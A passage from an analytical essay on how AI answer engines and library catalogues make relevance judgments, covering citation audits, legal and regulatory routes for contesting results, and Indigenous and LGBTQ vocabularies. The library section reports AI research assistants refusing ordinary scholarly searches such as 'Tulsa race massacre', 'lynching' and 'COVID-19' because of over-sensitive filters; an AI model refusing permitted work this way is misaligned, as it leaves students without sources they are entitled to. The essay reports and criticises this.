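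Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram before relying on it. It made no mistakes on 200 texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text. The true share of AI-written pages could therefore be well above 16%. But nobody has confirmed that the flagged pages were written by AI. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of them for a statement that the publisher had used AI and found none. Some were on a US government archive of biomedical research, where an author may have used a model only to tidy up the English.

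Readers can't tell whether a cited page was written by AI or by a person, though either can be accurate or wrong. The engines repeatedly cited one website whose homepage describes it as an "AI-powered research tool" and admits that accuracy is hard, but readers see this only if they click through. If similar models wrote several of the cited pages, agreement among those pages is weaker evidence than it looks.

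### Baidu's own pages

Nearly all these audits cover American products answering in English. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) translated 500 real English queries into Chinese and submitted both versions to Google and to Baidu, China's largest search engine, in June and July 2026.

For the Chinese queries, Baidu's AI answers cited 443 websites and Google's cited 2,843. Baidu's most-cited site accounted for 27.1% of its citations, compared with 6.6% for Google's. Baidu's top sources were mostly its own services, including its encyclopedia and its question-and-answer site. A Baidu answer still displayed 15 sources on average, so a reader could easily mistake it for a broad survey.

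Of the 3,183 websites that appeared in the two engines' Chinese answers, only 103 appeared in both. Yet the answers were alike, with a median cosine similarity of 0.813 between their embeddings. That score is only a rough measure, because two answers on the same subject can score highly while disagreeing about a crucial detail, and the embedding model processed only the start of longer answers. But it suggests that an engine could drop nearly all its sources, and those websites could lose their readers, without most users noticing a difference in the text.

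Li and colleagues collected the data in Milan, so people in China may see different results. The translated questions may also differ from the ones Chinese speakers would ask. Google does something similar on a smaller scale by favouring YouTube.

### Too sensitive to answer

The trigger rule is the closest thing these products have to a subject category, because it sorts every query into those that get an AI answer and those that don't. Xu and colleagues quote Google's general description of the rule, which says that an AI Overview appears when it adds something to ordinary results and Google has high confidence in its quality, and that Google limits overviews on "sensitive, explicit, rapidly evolving, or dangerous topics". Google doesn't publish the list of topics or the thresholds, so the category lacks what cataloguers call a scope note, which explains what a category covers.

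Outsiders can only estimate the rule from its results, which vary enormously with the queries they choose:

| Queries | Audit | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about named US politicians | Grossman and colleagues | 93.8% |
| Real searches on all subjects | Grossman and colleagues | 51.5% |
| Trending searches, December 2025 | Grossman and colleagues | 8.1% |
| Trending searches, spring 2026 | Xu and colleagues | 13.7% |
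| Trending searches on politics | Xu and colleagues | 7.5% |
| Trending searches on health | Xu and colleagues | 26.6% |
| Pregnancy and baby care | Hu and colleagues | 84% |
| Real searches in English, summer 2026 | Li and colleagues | 97.0% |

The two large audits found AI Overviews on 93.8% and 7.5% of political queries, a gap that their query wording may explain. The first used full questions of the form "What is the politician [name] known for?", while the second used trending searches, which were usually names or short phrases. In Xu and colleagues' data, queries that began with a question word got an AI Overview 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for all others.

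Phrasing probably doesn't explain the whole difference. When Grossman and colleagues had 1,000 ordinary questions rewritten as keywords (for example, "when was the first cell phone call made" became "first cell phone call"), the rate of AI Overviews fell only from 86.2% to 76.5%. News seems to matter more. In their trending set, topics less than five days old got an AI Overview 4.8% of the time, compared with 12.7% for older ones. One reason to hold back on fresh news is the risk of error. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, an AI Overview stated that Paul had won. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account contained that claim.

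Xu and colleagues think the low rate of AI Overviews for politics reflects undisclosed editorial choices. They may be right, but the rate alone is weak evidence. Beauty and fashion had an even lower rate (3.5%), and Google has no obvious reason to consider that subject dangerous. Two-word queries, which made up 41% of the data, got an AI Overview only 3.4% of the time whatever the subject, so a category full of politicians' names would have a low rate without any special rule. A better test would compare pairs of queries with the same form, length and age, only one of which is on a sensitive subject.

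A missing AI Overview could mean that Google considers the topic sensitive, that its system had low confidence in the answer, or that ordinary results were good enough, and users can't tell which from the screen. They still get the links, however, so being classed as too sensitive for an AI answer may not harm a topic and may even help it. In January 2026, the Guardian reported, in an article that Grossman and colleagues cite, that Google had removed some AI health summaries after they put users at risk.

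### Library assistants that would not search

The same kind of rule caused more trouble in libraries. Ex Libris, owned by Clarivate, sells the library search systems Primo and Summon, which both have a Research Assistant that uses scholarly sources to answer questions. Within a week of the Summon version's release in March 2025, librarians reported that it returned an error for "Tulsa race riot" and "Tulsa race massacre", two names for the 1921 attack by white residents on a Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma.

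Jay Singley, who works in a school library in North Carolina, then tested other subjects. Singley's *We Couldn't Generate an Answer for your Question* lists 13 more searches that failed that spring, including "Rwandan genocide", "Armenian genocide", "history of genocides", "lynching", "Gaza war", "january 6" and "COVID-19". The sources existed, but a filter stopped the assistant from looking for them.

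Ex Libris told librarians that the errors came from "safeguard policies enforced by our AI service provider" and were outside the control of Primo and Summon. It advised them to try other words, such as "tulsa black wall street". This works as a poor cross-reference, because it sends a reader looking for a massacre to the name of the neighbourhood where it happened. The advice also reached only the librarians who had complained. According to Singley, the company did not say which provider it meant, what the policies were or which other topics they affected.

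In *When AI Shadowbans Research*, librarians at Illinois Tech traced the problem to the content filter of Azure OpenAI, the Microsoft service Ex Libris uses to run its language model. Such filters check users' requests for signs of violence or hatred. The word "lynching" might set one off, but that makes no sense in a library, where almost everyone who types the word is studying the subject. The catalogue's old link from "Lynching" to criminal justice was offensive, but readers who looked up the word still found the books.

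Some failed searches began working over the following months. When Winona State University tested Primo's assistant on 24 September 2025, "Gaza War" still produced an error but "War in Gaza" produced a summary. "COVID-19" failed, while "How many people have died of COVID 19?" worked. The filter evidently reacted to wording as well as subject, so it sorted searches erratically. It gave users no rule to learn, unlike a catalogue cross-reference from "Heart attack" to "Myocardial infarction", which a librarian can learn and rely on for decades.

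In *Guardrails for Responsible AI*, an undated statement, Clarivate concedes that the filters were sometimes "over-sensitive". It says it has adjusted its settings so that searches on genocide and civil rights history now return results, while requests for instructions on building weapons remain blocked. This seems inconsistent with the original reply, since a company that can adjust the settings has at least some control over them. But the statement also shows why it is hard to tell who is responsible for a failed search. The developer of the model filters requests, the cloud service that hosts it adds its own filter, and Clarivate writes further instructions, for example to refuse questions about which electric car to buy. Any of the three could make a search fail, and the student sees the same error message in each case.

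Singley was "near certain" that a student who got this error would change topic without telling anyone. If so, the complaints that reached Ex Libris came from the people least affected, librarians who knew that the books existed. The University of Aberdeen's *AI-Powered Searching with Primo Research Assistant* now warns users about filtered topics and tells them to start again with a clear, detailed question, which is useful if they read the guide before searching.

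The assistants also leave out material for commercial reasons. Ex Libris' *015 Getting Started with Primo Research Assistant* lists the publishers and databases whose content the tool doesn't use, including Elsevier and JSTOR, two of the largest sources of academic articles. CARLI's *Primo VE Research Assistant*, an assessment for a consortium of Illinois libraries, adds that the tool excludes news and that users can't easily tell. Unlike the content filter, the list of exclusions is published, so librarians can read and dispute it. But it appears in the vendor's documentation, and Kong argues that such limits belong beside the answer.

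### Tracing a pattern to its cause

Auditors can sometimes explain an omission when a company has published the relevant rule. Grossman and colleagues noticed that Gemini never cited 21 well-known publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, although each appeared for at least 20 queries in both ordinary search and AI Overviews. All 21 had opted out through a setting, documented by Google, that tells the company not to use a site's pages for Gemini.

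AI Overviews also cited websites with this setting less often than ordinary search did, even though Google says the setting has no effect there. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for each site's popularity and subject matter. Google might be applying a rule it hasn't disclosed, or the sites that opt out might have something else in common, such as a style of writing that the system rarely selects. Researchers could measure the gap more precisely with more queries, but to learn which explanation is right they would need access to the system, or a group of publishers willing to switch the setting on and off at random.

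Determining what the engines should have cited is even harder. Grossman and colleagues found fewer government pages in AI Overviews than in Google's ordinary results, but those results are only one company's ranking. On a sample of 100 queries, Google's ordinary results had even less in common with Bing's than with Google's own AI answers. If the researchers had used Bing as the baseline, they might have reported different omissions.

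## 2014–2026: legal rights and company channels for challenging results

An audit can show that an answer engine leaves out certain kinds of source, but it doesn't oblige the company to do anything. Someone who wants a result changed needs a legal right, a regulator or a channel that the company has chosen to offer. The main ones in December 2026 are:

| Route | Who can use it | Ground | Who decides | Possible result |
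|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delisting (EU) | A named person | A result for their name is inaccurate, irrelevant, outdated or excessive | The search company, then a regulator or court | The link disappears from searches for that name |
| Competition complaint (EU) | Mostly businesses | A dominant company treats them unfairly | European Commission | Fines, binding changes |
| Digital Services Act complaint (EU) | Any user | The company broke the act | National regulators, European Commission | Enforcement, but no ruling on one answer |
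| Fair ranking rule (UK, from 17 December) | Anyone who publishes on the web | A manual penalty, or a change that distorts a market | Google, sometimes the regulator | Reconsideration, or talks about the change |
| Defamation suit (US) | A person or company | A false and damaging statement about them | A court | Damages |
| Publisher controls | A website's owner | None needed | The owner | The site leaves AI answers |
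| Feedback button | Any user | Anything | The company | Unknown |

### Results for a person's name

In 2010 Mario Costeja González complained to Spain's data protection agency about what Google showed when people searched for his name. The results included two newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property to pay social security debts, which he had settled years earlier. The agency let the newspaper keep the notices but told Google to remove the links, and Google challenged that decision in court.

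The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Google in *Google Spain* (2014), holding that a search engine's operator is responsible for the list it compiles about a person, even if every page on the list is lawful. The person can ask the operator to drop links that are inadequate, irrelevant, no longer relevant or excessive. The person's privacy normally outweighs the public's interest in finding the page, unless the public has a particular reason to find it, such as the person's role in public life.

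The applicant first sends the request to the search company, listing the web addresses and explaining what is wrong with each. The company weighs the objection against the public interest. In November 2014 European data protection authorities agreed on 13 criteria, which include the accuracy and age of the information and whether the person was a child at the time. If the company refuses, the applicant can turn to the national authority or a court. The Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that EU law doesn't require delisting worldwide, and in 2022 that people who say a page is wrong must supply evidence but needn't win a lawsuit against its publisher first.

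Google publishes running totals of these requests. *Five Years of the Right to Be Forgotten* (2019), a study by Google researchers and others, covers 3.2 million web addresses that people asked Google to delist. Google delisted a little under half of them. A thousand requesters, many of them law firms and reputation managers, made 16% of the requests.

Of the ways to challenge search results, this one is the most like a cataloguing dispute. The applicant argues about relevance under public criteria and can appeal. But Google doesn't publish the individual decisions, so outsiders can't check its consistency as Bailund and colleagues checked the Library of Congress's rejections. The remedy is also narrow, because the page can still appear in searches for anything other than the name.

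Delisting fits AI answers less well, because a false statement may come from the model rather than a web page. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself and got a false story that he had murdered two of his sons, mixed with correct details about his family and home town. The privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025, relying on the EU rule that personal data must be accurate. By then, ChatGPT searched the web to answer such questions and no longer repeated the story. Noyb argued that the false data might still be inside the model, where Holmen could not see or correct it.

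### EU rules for search engines

The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation, which has applied since July 2020, requires search engines to publish the main parameters that determine ranking and their relative importance. They don't have to reveal their algorithms or anything that would help people manipulate results. A website owner can therefore learn roughly which factors affect Google's rankings, but not why a particular page dropped.

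The regulation also requires marketplaces such as Amazon, and app stores, to run an internal complaints system. It doesn't require this of search engines, so a shop that Google demotes has no complaints procedure guaranteed by law. If Google demotes or delists a site because a third party reported it, the owner can ask to see the report. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation, arguing that newer laws cover much of what it does.

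One of those newer laws, the Digital Services Act (DSA), has the same gap. Social networks and other online platforms must give reasons when they remove or demote someone's post, hear complaints and take part in out-of-court dispute settlement. These duties generally don't apply to search engines. A search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year whether it creates "systemic risks", for example to public health, elections or freedom from discrimination. It must reduce the risks it finds, pay for an independent audit and give approved researchers access to data.

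Google Search and Bing have been on the EU's list of very large search engines since April 2023. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot on the list (Hajdari, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). OpenAI had declared far more users than the threshold, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

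Whether ChatGPT counted as a search engine was unclear, because it writes answers instead of listing links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued that the law should look at what the service does for its users. The act's wording supports treating ChatGPT as a search engine, since it covers services that return results "in any format".

OpenAI has about four months to comply with the extra duties. PPC Land gives the deadline as the end of December 2026, and Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) gives it as January 2027. Either way, the duties had not begun in early December.

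Any user can complain to a national regulator that a search engine has broken the EU's Digital Services Act. The regulator would then consider whether the company assessed and reduced its risks properly. A patient who thinks an answer about heart attacks should have cited other patients can't get a ruling on that answer.

### Publishers' complaints in Brussels

The Commission has been more forceful where Google competes with the businesses it ranks. The Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms from ranking their own services more favourably than other companies' services. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million for doing this in search results, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). (The rest of the €890 million was for Google's app store.) The European Commission's *Case DMA.100193*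 (2026) lists the Google services concerned, including flight and hotel search, maps, translation and sports results.

The EU search decision against Google came 28 months after proceedings opened. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, points out that the finding doesn't cover AI Overviews, Google's AI answers. Google changed its European results in September and announced that the change made them worse. All the figures supporting that claim came from Google, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it*.

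In December 2025 the Commission began a separate investigation into whether Google uses publishers' pages in its AI answers on unfair terms. Its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said the terms might also put rival AI developers at a disadvantage (quoted in DW). The European Publishers Council (2026) filed its own complaint in February, arguing that Google had turned "from a referral-based search service to an answer engine" that replaces the journalism it draws on.

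In July the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about a control that Google had announced in June, which lets sites leave AI search without losing their place in ordinary results. Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026) reports that the publishers' replies could determine the outcome. The Commission asked whether publishers would use the control. They may have reason not to, because a site that leaves gives up any visits the AI answer would have sent it.

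According to Stanciuc (2026), in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*, a French press association asked the country's competition regulator in August to make Google pay for AI Overviews. In October, three months after the feature arrived in France, five French publisher groups complained to the European Commission. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, reports that the groups have published neither the complaint nor any traffic figures, so outsiders can't yet judge how strong their evidence is.

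The Commission's case was still open at the end of October 2026, and European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct in online content use* notes that there is no legal deadline for ending it. The case could lead to binding changes or a fine of up to 10% of Google's worldwide revenue. Even a complete victory for the publishers would mainly settle whether they are paid for their content and can refuse its use. It wouldn't require Google to correct a misleading answer or cite a source it had overlooked.

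### The British rules

Britain has regulated ranking in more detail. Its competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), decided in October 2025 that Google has "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to set rules for the company's conduct. The CMA has since set one rule on publishers' content and another on fair ranking.

The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) requires Google to let any website withhold its pages from AI Overviews, AI Mode and Google's other generative AI while staying in ordinary search. Google must not rank a site lower for doing so. By its terms, the rule took effect on 3 December 2026, although Google has until March 2027 to offer control over individual pages. Google must also take reasonable steps to attribute content accurately. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), a summary of the rule, adds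 that Google must give publishers figures on how users engage with their content in AI answers.

Some publishers also wanted a way to get an answer corrected when it wrongly attributes something to them. The CMA refused, because Google might have to handle complaints from "a material fraction of Google's index of several billions of websites". It pointed publishers to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but admitted that publishers can't see what Google collects through them. A publisher who is still unhappy can withdraw the page.

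The size of the index is a poor guide to the number of complaints, since most site owners will never be misquoted or won't notice if they are. Google has also handled delisting requests for millions of URLs, each requiring a privacy judgment that is probably harder than checking whether a page contains a sentence. A site owner who withdraws a page leaves the answer uncorrected and makes Google use somebody else's page, which may be worse.

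The CMA also dropped a plan to make Google publish measurements of how factual its AI answers are, this time for a fairer reason. If Google alone had to publish such figures, readers would have nothing to compare them with, and rivals with worse answers might look better by publishing nothing. Google still has to explain how it measures factuality.

The ranking rule comes into force on 17 December 2026, six months after the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*. The rule covers unpaid results, including those inside AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google must rank them by "objective and non-discriminatory criteria", so it can't consider whether a publisher buys advertising, has a contract with Google or has opted out of AI answers. It must also apply the same criteria to its own services as to equivalent ones, with an exception of up to six months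 for new features.

Several companies, including the travel site Skyscanner, asked the CMA to define "objective" in a way outsiders could verify. The CMA replied in its *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) that the plain meaning was clear enough. That seems optimistic, because, as Gillespie observed in 2014, nobody has an independent standard for the most relevant result. In practice the rule excludes some commercial motives but lets Google decide what relevance means. Google (2026) had told the CMA that its systems already show the most relevant and highest-quality results.

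Google must give 30 business days' notice of a change that publishers can respond to, such as a new policy on spam. It must give 15 days' notice of other changes that may shift rankings significantly and that it can explain. The CMA's example is BERT, a language model that Google added in 2019 to interpret queries. Everyday adjustments need no notice. Thirty business days is twice the three weeks that the Library of Congress usually allows for comments on a heading, but Google doesn't have to invite comments.

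A publisher's options after a demotion depend on whether a person or a program demoted the site. If Google's staff penalised it by hand, the publisher can ask them to reconsider, and Google must give a substantive reply. If they removed the site from the index entirely, Google must also offer some form of dispute settlement. Most ranking is automatic, however, and there the publisher can only give feedback about a major change that harms a British market in which the publisher is active. If at least 50 publishers, a threshold Google itself suggested, do so within 30 business days, Google must send the details to the CMA.

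The CMA barred publishers from using this process to object to the purpose of a change or to complain solely that they now rank below someone else. Those are probably the complaints most publishers would want to make. A similar rule in cataloguing would let librarians tell the Library of Congress that a new heading had unexpected effects on bookshops, but not that the heading was wrong.

This is still more than publishers had before, and small ones benefit too, because the rule counts anyone who puts content on the web as a publisher. But the CMA first proposed that Google investigate complaints about harm to markets and publish a report. It then accepted Google's argument that this was the regulator's job, so whatever the CMA and Google conclude may never become public.

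### American courts

American law gives search companies much more freedom. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), eight New Yorkers who wrote and made videos about democracy in China sued Baidu for leaving their work out of its US search results, allegedly at the Chinese government's request. Judge Jesse Furman dismissed the case. He held that even if Baidu had deliberately excluded their work, the First Amendment protects its choice of which political speech to show, because that choice is an editorial judgment like a newspaper's choice of articles.

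On this reasoning, the more deliberate a political bias is, the better protected the company seems to be. But *Zhang* is one trial judge's decision and doesn't bind other courts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court also treated the selection of posts for a social media feed as protected expression. It left open whether that protection applies when an algorithm responds only to users' behaviour, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that a company expresses anything when it leaves the choice to an AI model. The protection may therefore be weakest for unintended preferences that a reranker picks up in training.

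The editorial argument also creates a legal risk for companies that write answers. If an AI answer is the company's own speech, the company may be liable when it is false. Section 230, a federal law, shields websites from liability for what other people publish. That protection covers a list of links, but it is much less likely to cover a sentence that the company's own model wrote.

So far it has been hard to win a defamation suit over a false answer. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025. The judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the statement as fact, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors. The judge also found that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. He hadn't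 shown harm either, because the journalist soon realised the statement was false and didn't publish it.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have a better case. It sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that wrongly said the state's attorney general was suing it, and it says it lost customers as a result. An answer at the top of a results page, with sources beside it, looks more like a statement of fact than a chatbot's reply to a sceptical journalist does. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 over false accusations in its AI products, after settling a similar suit against Meta.

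### Buttons, opt-outs and newspapers

Most people who dislike an AI answer will never take a complaint to a court or a regulator. They can press thumbs-down, which Google told the CMA works for systemic problems. That may be true, since thousands of presses on similar answers would help engineers find a fault. But the user gets no decision or reason, and nobody outside the company can see how many others objected.

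Website owners have stronger tools, since they can opt out through a setting without giving a reason. Google-Extended, which covers AI training and the Gemini chatbot, already works worldwide, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today*, and Google plans to offer the new search control worldwide too. These settings protect owners but leave readers less informed. The 21 publishers that Grossman and colleagues never saw in Gemini's citations had all opted out, and readers of those answers had no way to know it.

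Press coverage can get results changed much faster. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that AI Overviews gave misleading health advice. One listed normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for the patient's age, sex or ethnicity, so someone with serious liver disease might have thought their results were fine. Within days, Google removed the summaries for two queries about normal ranges. The newspaper then found that slightly different wordings, such as "lft reference range", still produced summaries.

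Google said it doesn't comment on individual removals, so there is no public record of which rule the summaries broke. A newspaper that can embarrass the company into acting therefore still can't cite the decision when the next bad summary appears. This route also depends on a reporter's interest, which dangerous advice about cancer will attract more easily than the steady omission of small clinics.

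### The group and the misled reader

These routes mostly serve named people and businesses. Delisting would not have helped a Black girl who saw the results of Noble's 2011 search for "black girls", and she had no website whose ranking had fallen. She couldn't have sued for defamation either, since American courts generally don't let a member of a large group sue over a statement about the whole group. A group's best option is probably the DSA, which counts discrimination as a systemic risk. But under the DSA, Google assesses the risk to the group without the group getting a hearing.

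A group can sometimes complain through an organisation that counts as a publisher. For example, a heart patients' charity with a website would count as one under the British ranking rule and could respond to a change that pushed patients' accounts down the results. But it would have to describe the harm as damage to a market, and it couldn't object to the purpose of the change if Google had meant to favour hospitals.

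Someone misled by an answer is in an even weaker position, at least in Europe. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column gave the treatment time as two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a woman who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that wrong advice doesn't make a newspaper a defective product, so the publisher wasn't liable under the EU's product liability rules. Such a reader may still have a claim under national law if she can prove negligence.

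A newer directive, which EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product but not information. An AI answer is information produced by software, so the courts will have to decide whether it counts as a product. Even if it does, the directive covers harms such as injury and property damage. A reader who was only misinformed, or who never learned that a better source existed, would have no claim under it.

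## Who should be able to contest a relevance judgment

The law gives named people and some businesses ways to challenge search results, but gives groups and misled readers very little. Whether that is fair depends on which of three rights they are asking for, and people often confuse the three. A right to be heard means that someone who can change the judgment must consider the objection. A right to reasons means that the objector learns why the judgment stands or changes. A right to decide means that the objector's view settles the matter.

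People can have the first two rights without the third. In 2014 the Library of Congress considered the Dartmouth students' proposal on "Illegal aliens", explained its refusal and kept the heading. In 2021 it dropped "Evacuation and relocation", its term for the wartime removal of Japanese Americans. Librarians had proposed "Forced removal and incarceration", but according to Bailund and colleagues, the Library changed "incarceration" to "internment".

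### People described by a category

People usually know better than a cataloguer what they call themselves, and a wrong name can hide books from them as well as insult them. Gene Joseph, a Wet'suwet'en and Dakelh librarian in British Columbia, recalled that First Nations people were bringing back their own names for their nations and villages in the late 1970s. It became a point of pride, Joseph said, "to be able to access information by our own name". *Indigenization of Knowledge Organization at the Xwi7xwa Library* (Doyle, Lawson and Dupont, 2015) quotes this and adds that literary warrant makes the problem worse. Missionaries, government agents and anthropologists wrote many of the older books about Indigenous peoples, so a heading based on those books repeats those writers' words.

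The Library of Congress now accepts much of this argument for Indigenous peoples. Its interim guidelines rank the evidence for a name, with a website or book by the people concerned first, followed by direct contact, preferably with a tribal government, elder or historic preservation office. Cataloguers should rely on other sources only when they can get neither. The people can also choose the form of the name, so a heading no longer has to end in "Indians".

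Nine Indigenous librarians and information professionals meet monthly to advise the Library of Congress on these changes, but the Library still makes the decisions. On their recommendation, it replaced the heading "Indians" with "Indigenous peoples—America" in 2025. According to the Library's *Project Overview*, the first phase changed or cancelled 179 headings, and work is under way on "Indians of North America", which Berman had left alone in 1971. Members of the communities described have much more control over three other vocabularies.

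### The Brian Deer system at Xwi7xwa

A. Brian Deer, a Kahnawake Mohawk librarian, rejected the standard schemes when he organised the library of the National Indian Brotherhood, a Canadian political organisation, between 1974 and 1976. He arranged the books by what the organisation did instead of by academic discipline. Joseph and another librarian, Keltie McCall, revised his scheme for the Union of British Columbia Indian Chiefs. Joseph then adapted it for a teacher-training collection that became the Xwi7xwa Library (pronounced "whei-wha") at the University of British Columbia.

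Xwi7xwa's version keeps related nations together. Class BK covers the Interior Salish, with BKD for the Stl'atl'imx, BKE for the Secwepemc and BKN for the Nlaka'pamux. The Library of Congress Classification lists peoples alphabetically, so the Tsimshian of British Columbia come next to the Tubatulabal of California. Xwi7xwa also adds the name anthropologists used, as in "Secwepemc (Shuswap)", for readers who know only that one.

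The library's own staff decide on classes and headings. Doyle and colleagues, who worked there, describe four kinds of justification for these choices: literature that Indigenous people wrote or informed, the names and terms that communities use now, the needs of teaching, and a duty to avoid harm. These can conflict. Lesson materials about the Secwepemc could be shelved with other books on that nation, which would keep materials on its culture together, or with lessons for the same school year, which would suit a trainee teacher. Such choices remain when Indigenous librarians are in charge, but it is then up to them to decide.

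Their control also depends on other people's software. In May 2004 the university changed its library system, and readers could no longer browse Xwi7xwa's subject headings. For several years they had to rely on keyword searches of a catalogue of six million records, less than 1% of them Xwi7xwa's. The staff got the Library of Congress to recognise their headings as a thesaurus in 2005, then spent many months negotiating with the software supplier. The library hired people to retype the headings in every record. A community with full authority over its vocabulary can still lose that authority in practice if the company that runs the search system doesn't use the vocabulary.

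The scheme is hard to apply more widely. According to a UBC Library guide, Deer meant it for small, specialised collections, it has no standard guidelines, and few libraries use it. X̱wi7x̱wa Library tells other libraries that each version has to suit its own library and audience. *Indigenous Curriculum Resource Centre Classification* (Edwards, 2025) adapts the scheme for Simon Fraser University and is already in its third version.

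### The Māori Subject Headings

New Zealand's Māori Subject Headings, Ngā Upoko Tukutuku, are a national list. The country's library association set up a working party in 1998, after research found that Māori library users had trouble finding material. In 2004 the researcher Sally Simpson held group interviews with students and staff at four places of higher education and with users of two library services. Te Rōpū Whakahau's *Ngā Upoko Tukutuku provides ubiquitous access to taonga* (2015) recounts this history. The first headings came out in September 2005.

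A working group of six to eight people, Te Whakakaokao, now develops the headings. At least four members must be Māori language contributors, and up to three are National Library cataloguers or indexers. According to the National Library of New Zealand's *Te Whakakaokao*, a governance group appoints the language contributors and directs the work. This group includes a representative from each of the National Library, the library association and Te Rōpū Whakahau, an association of Māori library workers. The state's library therefore shares control with two outside bodies. But members need their employers' permission to take part, which presumably favours people who already work in libraries or universities.

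Proposing a heading for Ngā Upoko Tukutuku is easier than under SACO. In 2019 Te Whakakaokao invited anyone handling an item in Māori or about Māori to email a suggestion. Each record defines the preferred term in Māori and English and links alternative words to it, so choosing one word doesn't erase the others. Where possible, the record also names the iwi (tribe) that a dialect word comes from, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *How Ngā Upoko Tukutuku works*.

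Te Rōpū Whakahau wants libraries to use the headings for everything they hold, not only for material by, for or about Māori. It argues that young people who grew up speaking Māori will want to look up any subject in the language. Here it is speaking for searchers, since a Māori speaker looking for a book on volcanoes isn't one of the people the book describes.

### The Homosaurus

A community's own vocabulary can also be built around a default reader. The Homosaurus, a vocabulary of LGBTQ terms, grew out of a list of Dutch keywords that staff at a University of Amsterdam documentation centre began in 1982. In *Building and sustaining the Homosaurus, an inclusive LGBTQ+ linked data vocabulary* (2026), St-Amour, Adolpho and colleagues, who help run it, acknowledge that an early version covered white gay men in more depth than anyone else.

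Anyone can suggest a term. The English-language committee asks whether the relevant communities use it widely or once did, whether it matters to LGBTQ subjects, and whether mainstream vocabularies already cover it well. A member drafts the term with a scope note and links to other terms, and the whole committee must approve it. Committees for other languages then review it before one of the two yearly releases. More than 150 institutions use the vocabulary, usually alongside LCSH.

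The Homosaurus Collective's *Board Descriptions and Structure* (2025) lists among its values the right of a person or marginalised group "to name themselves, and for that name to be used". The Collective has more than 40 members in nine countries, but LGBTQ people in general didn't elect them, and ordinary members have no fixed terms. The Homosaurus website lists nine members of an earlier editorial board. All were librarians, archivists or academics, and eight worked in the United States. Their authority came from knowledge of the subject and openness to suggestions. That seems a good enough basis for a vocabulary that any library can decline to use, but a weaker one for a vocabulary that everybody has to use.

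### Who speaks for a group

A federally recognised tribe usually has a government and an official website, which makes it unusually easy to consult. Even so, the Library of Congress warns in its guidelines that one people may belong to several tribal nations and one nation may include several peoples. Most groups, such as heart patients, have nothing like a government that could speak officially for them.

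In July 2023 the Library changed "Mormons" to "Latter-day Saints". *Less Talk More Action Adventures in Inclusive Metadata* (2023), a presentation by Atla, an association of religious and theological libraries, credits librarians at Brigham Young University with most of the preparation. The university belongs to the main Latter-day Saint church, so the librarians could be confident about what the church's leaders wanted.

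Atla also hopes to replace "Cults" with "New religious movements", because neither the groups nor the scholars who study them favour the older word. But a former member may think "cult" is the right word, and the heading describes her too. Since 2021 Atla has put both terms on its records, which helps searchers but doesn't settle who is right.

The rule that groups name themselves was hardest to apply in the dispute over "Trans-exclusionary radical feminism" and "Gender-critical feminism". *LCSH, Transparency, and the Impact of Collective Action* describes a ten-page statement in which librarians who opposed the change argued that the existing term was more common in print and that members of the movement had used it themselves. These arguments are stronger than the number of emails because they rest on evidence.

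Bailund and colleagues give a more general answer. They object to a Library of Congress instruction that groups insults to people's political views with insults to their race or sexuality. The objection has some merit, since a movement often chooses a name to advance its argument, as both sides of the abortion debate have done. They also want advisory groups to exclude organisations that claim to speak for a marginalised community but shut out its members, and organisations whose experts harm such communities.

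The first of these exclusions is fairly easy to apply, because anyone can check whether a charity for autistic people has autistic people on its board. The second requires someone to decide who is harming whom before the discussion starts. In the dispute over gender-critical feminism, who was harming whom was a large part of the disagreement.

A group's authority over its name doesn't extend to everything written about the group. A church can reasonably tell people what to call its members, but it shouldn't decide whether an answer about its finances cites a critical investigation. This distinction matters more for answer engines than it did for catalogues, because most of their decisions are about which sources to use.

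### Searchers

A relevance judgment is supposed to predict what will help the searcher, so searchers have an obvious claim to correct it. Microsoft already chose its grading prompt by how well it predicted searchers' preferences. Libraries have user warrant, the principle that users' needs and language can justify cataloguing choices, and Xwi7xwa takes into account that most of its users are not Indigenous.

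But searchers can judge only what they see, and Singley expected that students would change topic without complaining when their searches failed. Relying on searchers' preferences can also preserve a stereotype, or shut out a recovering patient who means something different by "heart attack" than most searchers do.

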